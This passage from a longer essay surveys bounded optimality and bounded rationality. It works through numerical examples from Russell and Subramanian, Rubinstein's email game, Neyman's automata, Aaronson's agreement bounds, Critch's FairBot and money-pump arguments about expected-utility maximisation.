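To find provably best programs, Russell and Subramanian turned to a simpler machine, an automated mail sorter. It reads the postcode on a letter and has to send it to a bin, or reject it, before the next letter arrives. Its program is a sequence of recognition procedures, each with a running time and an accuracy. When the next letter arrives, the sorter uses the answer from the most accurate procedure it has finished.

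If the sorter knows when the next letter will come, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If arrivals are random, it can help to run a quick procedure first, to have an answer to fall back on. In a small example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives an answer of quality 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and of quality 0.5 if it falls later, so this program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No program does better on this machine, though the 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25.

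Doubling the machine's speed halves the running times and changes the ranking.

| Program | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence earned about 7% more on the same hardware. The sequence also handled irregular arrivals better.

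They also proved a guarantee for sorters that have to learn their procedures. If the quality of each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the estimates of quality are accurate to within δ, the resulting program's quality is within ε + 2δ of the bounded-optimal program's. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.04. Both conditions hold only with high probability, so the guarantee does too. The bounded-optimal program is the best one for that machine, but it may still be far from ideal.

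### What changes as the machine gets faster

When each unit of time carries a fixed penalty, the best program in this model is the procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting the penalty for its running time. Suppose a heuristic makes choices worth 7 on average and takes 1 unit of computation. A full search makes the ideal choices, worth 10, and takes 6 units. The penalty is 1 per unit of time, and a machine of speed s does s units of computation in that time. The net value is then 7 − 1/s for the heuristic and 10 − 6/s for the search.

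| Speed s | Heuristic | Full search | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −2 | heuristic |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | heuristic |
| 5/3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | either |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7 | full search |
| 6 | 6.83 | 9 | full search |
| 60 | 6.98 | 9.9 | full search |

The heuristic does better than the search until s = 5/3, after which the search does better. The best attainable value does not jump at this point. It approaches 10 as s grows, because the best program does at least as well as the full search, which falls short of 10 by only 6/s. The same argument works for any problem on which some program's value tends to the ideal as the machine gets faster.

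The best agent's behaviour, however, changes all at once. It makes the same heuristic choices at every speed up to 1.6, then makes the ideal choice every time at 1.7. Someone who tested it only up to 1.6 might conclude that faster machines bring it no closer to the ideal.

The full search, which makes ideal choices at every speed, is the program most like the ideal agent. On a machine of speed 1, it earns 4, while the heuristic earns 6. Many AI researchers have started from programs that would be right given enough time and then tried to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such programs are a bad starting point for finding the best program, but they had no proof.

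The best program may also keep changing indefinitely as the machine gets faster. Suppose that for every positive whole number k there is a program that makes choices worth 10 − 1/k and takes k units of computation. On a machine of speed s, program k earns 10 − 1/k − k/s, which is highest when k is about the square root of s. At s = 100 the best program is number 10, which earns 9.8, and at s = 10,000 it is number 100, which earns 9.98. As s increases, the best program's earnings approach the ideal value of 10, but each program is best only for a limited range of speeds, and no program in the list makes choices worth 10.

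### The best policy and the best action

In 2020, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, published a forum post titled *What does it mean to apply decision theory?* For an agent that cannot compute expected utilities in time, applying decision theory could mean picking the action that an ideal agent would pick, or following the policy with the highest expected utility among those the agent can carry out. For an ideal agent these are the same, because the Bellman equation implies that the best policy takes the best action in every situation.

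King (2025), in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, argues that the two come apart once computation is limited. His example uses a hash function, which scrambles a string of bits in a way that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. The agent sees a scrambled 512-bit string and has to guess how often the digit "e" appears in the original, written in base 16. The original has 128 digits, each with a one-in-sixteen chance of being an "e", so the best blind guess is 8. (The post gives 32, which comes from dividing the number of bits by 16 instead of the number of digits.)

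The original that King scrambled contains ten, so the best action on that input is to say 10, and a logically omniscient agent would do so. But an 8-megabyte program can store only about 131,000 such strings out of about 10¹⁵⁴, so the best program almost certainly says 8. A reader objected that several originals may scramble to the same string, so "the original" is not well defined. Replacing the hash function with a random one-to-one scrambling would fix the example.

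King concludes that we can call a whole policy boundedly rational but never a single action. His example supports only the weaker claim that the best policy for a bounded agent sometimes takes an action that an ideal agent would reject.

### One program for many deadlines

The best program can change with the speed of the machine, the deadline and how much delay reduces the value of acting, so results about it may not hold when these change. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is a fixed factor k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. They compare programs by their worst result at each level of complexity. Computer scientists similarly call a sorting method optimal even though another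 may be three times faster.

In the example with the heuristic, the full search has this property at every speed with k = 6. On a machine six times faster it earns 10 − 1/s, which is more than the heuristic's 7 − 1/s on the original. The heuristic lacks the property on any machine of speed 2 or more, because the full search earns at least 7 there and the heuristic always earns less than 7, however large k is. The looser standard therefore favours the program most like the ideal, even on slow machines where the heuristic earns more, and it allows a factor of six in speed that matters a great deal to someone with only one machine.

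In return, a single program can meet the standard for every deadline. This universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the deadline is t, which is at least 1 second. The first run designed for a deadline of t or more takes less than 2t, and that run and all the earlier ones together take less than 4t. A machine four times faster therefore finishes that run by time t, with an answer at least as good as the one the best program for t gives on the original machine.

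With the three mail-sorting procedures, the universal program does nothing in its first run, uses the 2-second procedure in its second and third runs, and uses the 7-second procedure in its fourth. On the faster machine, it produces an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the program that runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second procedure reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds.

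The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program returns its best answer then. If delay instead lowers the answer's value, the program needs a target quality at which to stop, much as Simon's house seller needs a lowest acceptable price. In Russell and Subramanian's proof, the designer supplies this target.

They speculate that designs meeting the looser standard will stay the same over a wide range of machine speeds, as long as the machine is neither very small nor powerful enough to compute the ideal choice.

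### Why approximation does not rescue the ideal

Computer scientists have proved that many Bayesian calculations are intractable, meaning roughly that in the worst cases the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Defenders of the ideal often reply that bounded agents can at least approximate its calculations. *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, is about psychologists who model people as Bayesian reasoners. It cites further proofs that approximating these Bayesian calculations is intractable too.

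Even a rough approximation can be hard. Suppose there are 140 statements and a complicated condition that some combinations of true and false might satisfy. Someone flips a fair coin for each statement to make it true or false, then flips one more coin. An honest witness reports that either the last coin landed heads and the combination satisfies the condition, or the last coin landed tails and every statement came out false. If m combinations satisfy the condition, an ideal Bayesian now has a credence of m/(m + 1) that the last coin landed heads, which is 0 if no combination satisfies the condition and at least one half if any does.

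An agent that always came within 0.2 of the ideal credence could therefore tell whether such a condition can be satisfied. This problem is of the same kind as Cherniak's consistency check, and most computer scientists believe no method can solve it quickly in every case. The agent might try to estimate the credence by simulating the coin flips and keeping only the runs that fit the report. If only one combination satisfies the condition, the agent would need about 10⁴² runs to get one that fits.

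Kwisthout and colleagues left open the possibility that brains run approximate Bayesian algorithms. They recommended looking for restrictions on the problem that make the calculation tractable, and checking whether the situations people face meet them. For example, computers can calculate exact credences quickly if the pattern of dependence among the variables is close to a tree and each variable has only a few possible values. Finding the most probable explanation of some evidence also becomes tractable when that explanation is very probable. The simulation in the coin example would work well if the report had a one-in-ten chance of being true, because the agent could then keep one run in ten.

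These proofs concern worst cases, whereas bounded optimality averages over the environments an agent is likely to meet. The best program for an agent could therefore be nearly Bayesian on familiar problems and far from Bayesian on others, which makes it hard to apply the general advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian. The forum post *Against strong bayesianism* objects that the suggestive names of Bayesian concepts hide how much we rely on intuition when we translate the ideal into ordinary reasoning.

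### Heuristics as solutions or as alternatives

Psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain how people think. One of them, Tom Griffiths, calls this approach resource rationality in *Humans* and relates it to Russell's work. *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), by Falk Lieder and Griffiths, sets out a method for it. The researcher specifies the problem a mental process solves and the environment it operates in, then works out which of the algorithms available to the mind best balances good results against the time and computation they require. If people's behaviour does not match that algorithm, the researcher revises the assumptions about the mind's resources and tries again.

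Edward Vul and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning in 2014 to people who decide by imagining a few possible outcomes. Suppose one of two options has a 0.7 probability of being right. A person imagines outcomes drawn from these probabilities and picks the option that comes up most often. She is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, and close to 70% with very many. If carrying out a decision takes as long as drawing ten samples, she makes the most right decisions per hour by drawing one sample each time. If she could draw samples ten times faster, and carrying out a decision took as long as before, the best number would be seven.

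This method risks making almost any habit look rational. *Dynamic programming and behavioral rules* proves that any rule of behaviour solves infinitely many decision problems, in a sense that allows for approximate optimisation. We therefore learn little from finding one problem for which a habit is optimal. Lieder and Griffiths's approach is informative only if researchers have independent evidence about the environment and the costs.

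In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue that a heuristic that ignores information can be more accurate than a method that uses all of it. They reject the idea that heuristics are low-effort approximations to optimisation.

A simple method can do better than a fuller one when the fuller one estimates too much from too little data. Suppose a simple rule has one number to estimate and a permanent squared error of 0.1 because it leaves things out. A complicated rule has ten numbers to estimate and no permanent error. Each estimated number adds 1/n to the expected squared error when n observations are available. With 20 observations, the simple rule's error is 0.15 and the complicated rule's is 0.5. The errors are equal at 90 observations, and the complicated rule is better beyond that. A faster computer would not change any of these figures, because the complicated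 rule is short of data.

This does not show that the simple rule beats an ideal Bayesian, because an ideal Bayesian who knew roughly how large the omitted effects were likely to be would take that into account and predict at least as well as either rule on average. Gigerenzer replies that outside small, well-understood problems nobody knows the right probabilities, and that there is therefore no definite optimum for a heuristic to approximate.

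That reply is also a problem for bounded optimality, which ranks programs by their expected utility over environments with known probabilities. Jesse Clifton and a co-author make a related complaint in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bounded agents may say that they use heuristics because these perform well, but Clifton and the co-author doubt that any account of good performance both respects an agent's ultimate goals and gives it much guidance. One account they consider is convergence to high utility or accuracy, with logical induction as an example.

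### Deciding how to decide

Bounded optimality also leaves out the work of finding the best program. This work is small for an engineer who designs a mail sorter once and runs it for years, but an agent that has to choose its own way of thinking must do it each time it chooses.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers an agent who is deciding whether to turn left or right and can calculate first. If both turns now seem worth 5, and calculating would raise the expected result to 5.3, minus 0.5 for the calculation itself, she should turn without calculating. But she had to think to arrive at these figures, and she could have asked whether that thinking was worthwhile.

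In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. A fuller description of the problem includes choosing how to think about it, a still fuller one includes choosing how to choose a way of thinking, and there seems to be no reason to stop. I. J. Good proposed that agents should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to thinking, but Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original problem. The softmax agent avoids this difficulty only because its thinking penalty does not include the work of finding the best probabilities.

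Some economists try to solve the whole hierarchy at once. In 1991, Barton Lipman extended it until adding further levels made no difference, and looked for the best option there. Thorstad replies that no bounded agent faces this limit problem, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the one below, and higher levels soon add little. Philippe Mongin looked for an act that every sufficiently high level of deliberation would lead to. He found one only for agents whose deliberation recommends the same act whatever the state of the world, and such agents ignore their evidence. Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and taking an option that is good enough, but people can also deliberate about what counts as good enough.

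Thorstad responds by judging each level separately by the same maximising standard. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has higher expected utility, counting the costs of deliberation. Someone who cannot control how she chooses a way of thinking does not face that decision, so most people face only the first few levels. Each decision can have a rational solution even if the hierarchy as a whole has none.

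Rational thinking can therefore lead to an irrational act. Thorstad imagines someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of a conference and meets a few other conditions. She passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely satisfactory one near her price limit. Her method saved time and may have been the best available, but Thorstad considers her booking irrational because the other room had higher expected utility. Simon and many later writers would call the booking rational because it came from an appropriate procedure. Thorstad's evidence against them is that people usually want to change such choices when someone points out what they missed.

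Thorstad therefore accepts verdicts on single actions, which King rejects. In the hash example, we can reach a verdict by Thorstad's standard only after deciding whose probabilities count. The answer 8 is a mistake by the ideal agent's probabilities but the best guess by any probabilities a bounded agent could work out in time.

Thorstad's answer shows that a bounded agent can face well-defined decisions at several levels, but it does not specify when the agent should stop thinking. Bounded optimality instead evaluates whole programs. Every program that finishes in time stops deliberating at some point, and its expected utility already includes the results of stopping then.

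## Groups of agents that fall just short of ideal knowledge or reasoning

When agents deal with one another, each has to predict what the others will do. Game theorists usually assume that players reason perfectly and that certain facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. No real group meets these conditions exactly. In some games a group that nearly meets them behaves almost as an ideal group would, but in others it behaves quite differently.

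### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) describes two players who face one of two coordination games, but only one player learns which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls the players Lizzi and Joanna and gives the two games probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| Choices | First game (0.51) | Second game (0.49) |
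|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 2 each |
| Only one chooses B | −3 for her, 0 for the other | −3 for her, 0 for the other |

Only Lizzi learns which game it is. If it is the second game, her computer sends a message to Joanna's, which automatically confirms it. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with probability 0.01, and the exchange stops at the first loss, after 100 messages on average. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent and chooses.

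In the first game Lizzi chooses A, which is never worse for her than B and is better if Joanna chooses A too. If Joanna receives no message, either it is the first game (probability 0.51) or the network lost the first message (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). She is 99% sure it is the first game, so she also chooses A.

If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, the network lost either the message (0.01) or the confirmation (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099), so the probability that Joanna got nothing is 0.5025. Joanna chooses A if she got nothing. Even if she were certain to choose B otherwise, B would be worth 0.5025 × (−3) + 0.4975 × 2 = −0.51 to Lizzi, while A would be worth 0. So Lizzi chooses A, although she knows they are playing the second game. If Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more, Joanna has to make the same calculation about Lizzi. The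 argument continues through any number of messages, so both players always choose A.

They therefore get 2 in the first game and 0 in the second, or 1.02 on average. If the game were common knowledge, they could get 2 every time. A more reliable network does not raise the average. With a loss rate of one in a million, the computers send about a million messages in the second game, and the players still average 1.02. As with Norton's ellipsoid, the limit of the series (here 1.02) differs from the value at its end (2). According to *Faulty Communication*, the problem also arises with more realistic message timing and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

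Lizzi and Joanna reason perfectly and lack only common knowledge, so weaker reasoning could help them. A player who can follow the argument for only ten steps never concludes that she should choose A after a hundred messages. If two such players each expect the other to choose B at that point, both will choose B and get 2.

### Measuring closeness to common knowledge

After a hundred messages, Lizzi knows that it is the second game, knows that Joanna knows it, and so on through many levels. If closeness is measured by the number of levels, the players seem close to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, measure closeness by probability instead. An event is p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and everyone gives the fact a probability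 of at least p whenever that event happens. With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

By this measure, Lizzi and Joanna are far from common knowledge. Suppose the computers sent exactly 20 messages. Lizzi cannot tell whether the network lost her last message, the 19th, or Joanna's reply to it, so she gives a probability of only 0.4975 to the event that at least 20 were sent. The same problem arises for any number in place of 20, so the second game is never common p-belief when p is one half or more.

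Suppose instead that Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's sends no confirmation. If the message arrives, Joanna is certain that it did and Lizzi gives this a probability of 0.99, so it is common 0.99-belief that they are playing the second game. Lizzi can now choose B in that game, which is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95 to her if Joanna chooses B whenever she gets the message. Over both games, Lizzi averages 1.98 and Joanna 1.99, and both averages approach 2 as the loss rate approaches zero. Confirmations do no harm if everyone knows which message is the last, because its sender can be 99% sure that it arrived, but Rubinstein's game has no last message.

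Monderer and Samet's measure thus restores continuity, because if the game is very likely to be common p-belief with p close to 1, players can do almost as well as they would with common knowledge. We can also work out in advance how high p has to be. Suppose a p-evident event happens only in the second game, and each player chooses B when she gives this event a probability of at least p. By choosing B rather than A, she then gains 2 with probability at least p and otherwise loses at most 5, so B is the better choice if p is at least 5/7. This avoids the difficulty with Strevens's advice about measures, because we can choose the measure without first knowing how the players will behave.

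### Memory and cooperation

In the email game, players reason perfectly but lack a little knowledge. Players can also know everything about a game but lack the memory to carry out every strategy. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. In each round, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Ideal players defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and so on back to the first round. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of this game consists of constant defection, yet people in experiments often cooperate.

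Abraham Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that players who maximise their payoffs can cooperate if there is a limit, even a very large one, on how complex their strategies may be. He models each strategy as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, and measures complexity by that number. The current state determines the machine's move, and that state and the other player's move together determine the next state.

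An automaton with two states can cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 201 points instead of 200 but requires 100 states. A smaller automaton that reaches round 100 without defecting has already returned to an earlier state, so it keeps cooperating as long as the other player does. With 99 states, an automaton can first defect in round 99 at the latest, which earns 98 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 200 points, the same as constant cooperation. Constant cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both players have between 2 and 99 states.

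This simple equilibrium fails at 100 states, but other cooperative equilibria exist with far more states. Roughly, the players can follow a pattern of moves so complicated that it uses nearly all their states and leaves too few to count the rounds. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a general condition for games of n rounds in which both players have at least n states. If at least one player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the equilibrium payoffs per round converge to the set of all feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she can guarantee herself. In this prisoner's dilemma, that set includes a payoff of 2 for each player.

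In a game of n rounds, a player with 2ⁿ − 1 states has one for every possible history of the other player's moves and can carry out any strategy. If both players have that many, the limit on memory no longer matters, and in every equilibrium both defect in every round. For 100 rounds, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states per player.

| What grows | Equilibrium payoff per round in the limit |
|---|---|
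| Memory, with the number of rounds fixed | 1 |
| Rounds, with memory fixed at two or more states | 2 is possible |
| Both, with memory at least n but less than exponential in n | 2 is possible |
| Both, with memory of 2ⁿ − 1 states or more | 1 |

Whether players approach ideal players as their memory grows therefore depends on how fast the game gets longer. Even where cooperation is possible in equilibrium, constant defection is also an equilibrium, so Neyman's result does not show that bounded players will cooperate.

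Whether a bounded player does as well as an ideal one also depends on how its memory compares with its opponent's. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ, so ideal players average zero. Neyman reports a theorem by Ben-Porath that a player with n memory states can still average about zero, as ideal players do, if the opponent's memory grows more slowly than exponentially in n. The player only has to repeat a random sequence of n moves. But if the opponent has more than about 2ⁿ states, the player eventually loses nearly every round, because the opponent can keep guessing at the sequence until a guess fits.

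### Bayesians who talk to each other

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal Bayesians have the same prior and their credences in some event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if neither knows the other's evidence.

This theorem still holds approximately when common knowledge is only approximate. Monderer and Samet proved that credences that are common p-belief can differ by at most 2(1 − p), and Neeman's *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1993) lowered this bound to 1 − p. The difference can reach the lower bound. Suppose there are three possible states with prior odds of 1 : 9 : 1. Alice cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob cannot tell state 2 from state 3. If the true state is 2, Alice is certain that the state is 1 or 2, while Bob's credence in this is 0.9. Each also gives a probability of 0.9 to state 2,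 the only state in which they have these two credences. The credences are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1.

Aumann's theorem does not specify how long two people must talk before they agree. Suppose a quantity starts at 0, increases by 2/3 if Alice's fair coin landed heads, and increases by 1/3 if Bob's did. Each sees only their own coin. Alice has heads and expects 5/6. Bob has tails and expects 1/3. When she announces 5/6, he infers that she has heads and changes his estimate to 2/3. When he announces this, she infers that he has tails and changes her estimate to 2/3 as well.

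The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that such exchanges need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring two estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ under the shared prior. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 1,000 messages, however much each person knows. The estimates may take many digits to write down, but two-bit messages are enough if the number of messages can be larger by a constant factor. For a fixed δ, the total is therefore of order 1/ε² bits.

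The proof tracks the average square of the estimates. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob updates his using all the information he can infer from it. The average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. If the two still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε². Since it can never exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

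The agents in this theorem are still ideal, because updating on each message may mean considering an astronomical number of possible states. Aaronson then considers agents who can only calculate the quantity for a given state and draw random samples of the states that they or the other person might consider possible. These agents cannot reliably imitate ideal ones if the message depends on whether an estimate is above or below a threshold, because they cannot tell which message to send when the exact estimate is very close to the threshold. Aaronson solves this by having even the ideal agents add a little random noise to their messages. The ideal agents still agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages, and small errors in the bounded agents' estimates now make little difference to what they announce.

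The bounded agents can then imitate the ideal ones so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the agents' knowledge and all their messages, can hardly tell which kind sent the messages. The time this takes does not depend on how much the agents know, and is exponential in a quantity of order 1/(δ³ε⁶), up to logarithmic factors. For ε = δ = 1/2, Aaronson's bound is more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ samples and calculations, while Lloyd's limit for the whole universe is about 2³⁹⁹ operations. Aaronson expects that better methods could greatly reduce the computation needed, especially for agents who can sample states that fit the messages so far.

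Later work has improved some of these bounds. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) considers agents who reveal only which action they would take, and finds that order 1/(εδ) rounds are enough, however many dimensions their beliefs have. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open the questions of when agents can agree with little computation and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct. For example, Alice and Bob might each see one of two fair coins and want to know whether the coins match. Both have a credence of one half, so they agree at once, although they could work out the answer by sharing what they saw.

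Aaronson first suspected that honest people disagree because communication is difficult, but he came to think the reason is that they lack a common prior. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice tells him that she gives them 90%. If they are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his estimate to rise, on average, to 90%, but few people have conversations like that. To show how real priors arise, Aaronson gives the example of a five-year-old at Sunday school, who is acquiring a prior about religion rather than updating one that everyone shares.

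### Programs that read each other's code

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy that differs only by a comment in the code. Critch's FairBot instead searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

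If two FairBots meet, both cooperate for large enough k. One might expect both to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other and so both searches should fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem is that if a proof system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If p is provable, the FairBots will find the proof and cooperate, which makes p true. The system can prove this conditional from their code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove p. But the original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so earlier researchers could apply it only to imaginary programs that can search for proofs without limit.

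In Critch's version, p(k) is a statement about a number k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Let E(n) be a number of characters that is enough to prove that a proof of n characters exists. Critch requires f(k) to grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. He expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, as it does for FairBot, where f(k) = k.

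The proof starts from a self-referring sentence ψ(k): "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true". Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. The system can then prove that this short proof exists, and combining the two gives a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters. By the starting assumption, p(k) is then true. This proves ψ(k). The argument is a single text that covers all large k, and applying it to one value of k only requires writing out that number, which takes about log k characters. So for large enough k, ψ(k) has a short proof and p(k) is true.

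Critch extends the result to programs with different code. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists within k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate once both values of k pass some threshold, if G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ) for some f that meets the growth condition and grows more slowly than k. If E is proportional to n, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. An opponent 1,000 characters long then adds 7 million characters to the limit on proof length.

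Critch proves that the thresholds exist but does not calculate them. Searching every possible text would be infeasible even for short proofs. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹²⁰ texts of 60 characters, equal to the number of operations in Lloyd's estimate. A practical FairBot would need a much better way of finding proofs.

### Where there is room for error

Aaronson's and Critch's results hold for bounded agents because their proofs tolerate some shortfall from the ideal. Aaronson requires only approximate agreement, and the noise he adds hides small errors in the estimates. In Critch's theorem, the part of the proof that depends on k needs only about log k characters, while FairBot can search proofs of up to k characters, so the margin grows with k.

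The email game leaves no such room. To choose B in the second game, a player needs to be at least 60% sure that the other will choose it too, but a player whose last message went unanswered is always slightly less than 50% sure that it arrived, even on a nearly perfect network. With a single message and no confirmation, Lizzi is 99% sure, which leaves plenty of room. The argument for defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also requires exactness, because it starts with a player who can defect in precisely the last round, which a player who can count to 99 but not to 100 cannot do.

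Aaronson and Critch each relax only some of the ideal conditions. Aaronson's bounded agents still have exactly the same prior. Critch's programs have limited searches but know each other's code perfectly. If a FairBot had a one-in-a-million chance of having read an outdated version of its opponent's code, it could not prove that its actual opponent will cooperate, and Critch's theorem would not apply.

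## Whether exploitation pushes agents towards maximising expected utility

An agent with inconsistent preferences may lose money to anyone who notices the inconsistency. Many writers on AI have argued that this threat drives agents towards the ideal as they improve. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate "rational economic behavior".

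Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) sets out the usual argument. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. According to the argument, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will choose a dominated strategy in some situation. Capable agents will avoid such strategies, so they will look like expected-utility maximisers.

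### Circular preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a dollar to swap any of them for the one it prefers. It starts with A and $100.

| Trade | Holding afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | A | $100 |
| pays $1 to swap A for C | C | $99 |
| pays $1 to swap C for B | B | $98 |
| pays $1 to swap B for A | A | $97 |

The agent has A again, is $3 poorer and is ready to start another round. In Steve Omohundro's version, which needs no trader, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities.

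This pump works only on an agent that looks no further than the next trade. Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* how foresight prevents it. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can see that if it holds B, it will pay to get A back. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it pays a dollar for C and makes no further trades.

Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The agent holds A, knows the whole list of offers, and can accept only one of them:

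1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If the agent refuses all three offers, it keeps A for nothing. But it knows that it would accept C if it got that far. When B is on offer, it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So at the start it is choosing between B and A minus a dollar. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays a dollar to keep something it already had. In a longer version, it pays more than $1 million. The agent can avoid this only by changing its preferences or acting against them.

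### Waste without an exploiter

Yudkowsky also argues that inconsistency is wasteful even when nobody exploits it. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose the administrator pays $600,000 per life in one department and turns down chances to save lives for $500,000 each in another. Moving $3 million between the departments would save six people instead of five. If no such move would save more lives, the administrator's spending fits a single price per life, apart from complications with options too big for the budget. A smaller inconsistency wastes less. With prices of $510,000 and $500,000, the administrator would have to move $25.5 million to save one more person.

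The argument establishes less about an agent that cares about several things and has not settled how to weigh them. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. Suppose she will get three offers, once each, in this order: buy 2 oranges for 8 apples, sell an orange for 2 apples, and sell an orange for 3 apples. She has seven possible plans.

| Plan | Apples | Oranges | Dominated by |
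|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 8 | 1 | none |
| Buy oranges | 0 | 3 | none |
| Buy oranges, sell one for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | buying oranges and selling one for 3 |
| Buy oranges, sell one for 3 apples | 3 | 2 | none |
| Buy oranges, sell one at each price | 5 | 1 | refusing everything |
| Only sell her orange for 2 apples | 10 | 0 | selling it for 3 |
| Only sell her orange for 3 apples | 11 | 0 | none |

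In Yudkowsky's version, Alice accepts all three offers and loses 3 apples for nothing. If she avoided dominated plans, she would still have four plans to choose from, and she could pick one without any view about how many apples an orange is worth.

If Alice cares about averages and can toss a coin, she can also rule out the plan that leaves her with 3 apples and 2 oranges. Tossing a coin between refusing everything and only buying oranges gives her 4 apples and 2 oranges on average, which is better. Each of the three remaining plans is best at some exchange rate. Selling her orange for 3 apples is best if an orange is worth less than 3 apples to her, refusing everything is best if it is worth between 3 and 4, and only buying oranges is best if it is worth more than 4. An observer can therefore always find a rate that fits what she does. But avoiding waste does not determine that rate, and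 another Alice with the same preferences could act on a different one.

### Gaps in preferences

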